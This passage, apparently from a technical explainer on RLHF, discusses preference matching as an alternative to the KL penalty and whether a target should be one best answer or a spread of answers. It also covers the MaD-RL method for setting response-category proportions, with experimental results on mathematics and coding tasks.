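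Replacing the KL with another divergence from the reference policy does not remove the bias, because the reference odds stay in the formula. Xiao and colleagues show that, among penalties that depend only on the policy's own probability for a response, essentially one leads to the preference shares. It gives the objective

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],\qquad\text{with the optimum}\qquad\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(r(x,y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(r(x,y'))}.$$

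The average of $-\log\pi$ is the policy's entropy, so this objective, called *preference matching*, rewards variety. It has no reference policy, and its optimum is the same as that of the unanchored set loss at $\beta=1$.

It also has the same weakness, in that only the reward model's score discourages meaningless text. After training with this objective, OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens over which the model spreads its probability at each step. For Llama-2-7B, the figures were 7.2 and 5.5.

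Xiao and colleagues therefore use the entropy term only where the reference policy's probability exceeds a threshold, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, and the usual KL term elsewhere. Hardly any long response has a probability that high, so the code presumably applies the threshold to each token. The theorem is about whole responses and does not cover that case.

To measure the effect, they sampled two responses per prompt and computed the KL divergence from the policy's shares to the reward model's. It fell 29% for Llama-2-7B, from 2.23 to 1.57, and 41% for OPT-1.3B, from 1.16 to 0.68. The remaining mismatch is large. For comparison, the divergence is 0.69 when the reward model scores two responses equally and the policy puts all its probability on one of them. In the OPT-1.3B setting with the lowest divergence, responses also became about twice as long, perplexity rose from 6.8 to 7.1, and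 entropy fell slightly even though the method rewards entropy. They also assumed that the reward model's scores were calibrated, without checking them against people's choices.

A more basic problem is that preference matching treats each phrasing of an answer as a separate option, although people's preferences are about the answers themselves. Suppose 70% of people prefer apples and 30% prefer oranges, and there are ten ways of phrasing the answer "oranges" for each way of phrasing "apples". If every phrasing gets the score of its answer, the optimal policy answers "oranges" 81% of the time. The reference policy normally prevents this, because its probabilities reflect how people actually phrase things. Those probabilities also reflect any opinions the model picked up in pretraining, and the KL term preserves both. Whether the reference policy's influence is a bias or a sensible prior depends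 on whether the opinions or the phrasing matter more for the prompt.

### One best answer or a spread of answers

A 70% probability of choosing response A over response B can mean two different things. On a factual question, it may mean that the labellers are 70% sure A is right. If that confidence is justified, a policy that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time is right in $0.7^2+0.3^2=58\%$ of cases, while always answering A would be right in 70%. On a question of taste, it may mean that 70% of people prefer A, and then always answering A ignores the other 30%. The score gap is 0.85 in both cases, so we cannot tell them apart from the reward model's output.

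Xiao and colleagues accept part of this point, since they want preference matching only for prompts without a single correct answer. In their example, a restaurant chain is choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish and needs to know whether customers prefer the vegan dish by 90 to 10 or the meat dish by 80 to 20. But if the model samples its answers in proportion to customers' preferences, the chain would have to ask it many times to estimate these shares. A single response that states the shares would be more useful, and maximising a suitable reward can produce one.

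In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that the aim in most question answering is a high reward, not a particular distribution. A mathematics problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording or punctuation, and any one of them will do. They study learning from examples of good answers, without scores. If the rule for what counts as correct belongs to a limited class, a learner can answer almost as well as the person who wrote the examples, even when it cannot learn how that person chooses among correct answers. Fitting the examples by maximum likelihood can fail in this setting.

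The argument does not apply directly to set losses, because their target comes from a formula rather than a person's habits. But it is a reason to judge them by the quality of the resulting answers rather than by how small the divergence becomes. If the goal is a single best answer, the distribution is then a way to limit how far the policy moves from the reference while the reward model is imperfect. Someone who wants varied answers for their own sake can reward variety explicitly instead of relying on the reward scores to have the right scale.

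### Setting the proportions directly

*MaD-RL* (September 2026) takes this explicit route. A fixed rule sorts responses into categories, for example by the language of the solution, and the user specifies what share each category should have, so the target doesn't depend on the scale of a reward model's scores. For each prompt, the training algorithm samples a group of responses and counts how many fall in each category. A response in category $z$ gets an additional reward of $\log(t_z/f_z)$ for the reverse KL or $t_z/f_z-1$ for the forward KL, where $t_z$ is the category's target share and $f_z$ is its observed share of the group. With a target of 20%, each response in a category that makes up half of the group gets $\log0.4\approx-0.9$ under the reverse KL, while a response that is the only one of 16 in its category gets $\log3.2\approx1.2$.

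The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics in five human languages and on coding problems in five programming languages. The additional reward made up 10% to 45% of the total, and correctness made up the rest. One target gave each language 20% of the output. The other excluded the first two languages listed (English and Chinese, or Python and C++) and divided the output equally among the other three.

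| Task | Pass@1, correctness only | Pass@1, with target shares |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.7% | 80.2–84.0% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 46.7% | 38.1–45.4% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 37.9% | 31.7–35.2% |

The ranges cover medians for both targets and four divergences. With training on correctness alone, the language mix started nearly even and drifted to Chinese on GSM8K, Spanish on MATH and Python on CodeContests. With the additional reward, the mix stayed much closer to the even target in every run, but accuracy was 1.2 to 8.5 points lower. Some of that drop is unavoidable if the model is worse at programming in the languages the target requires.

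The reverse KL fitted the targets best in five of the six combinations of task and target. The forward KL did best in a simpler test without a correctness reward, where the model only had to name one of five valid options, so neither direction is better in general.

To specify proportions, someone must choose the shares, and a program must be able to recognise the categories. This is easy for languages and hard for qualities such as originality. Specifying proportions also does not solve the problem of missing samples. In some runs, a category that should have had a substantial share fell below 2% of responses. Once all the responses in a group belong to one category, they receive the same additional reward, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. Training then has no signal to bring the missing category back. Fine-tuning the model first on examples from all five categories reduced this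 risk in the experiments.
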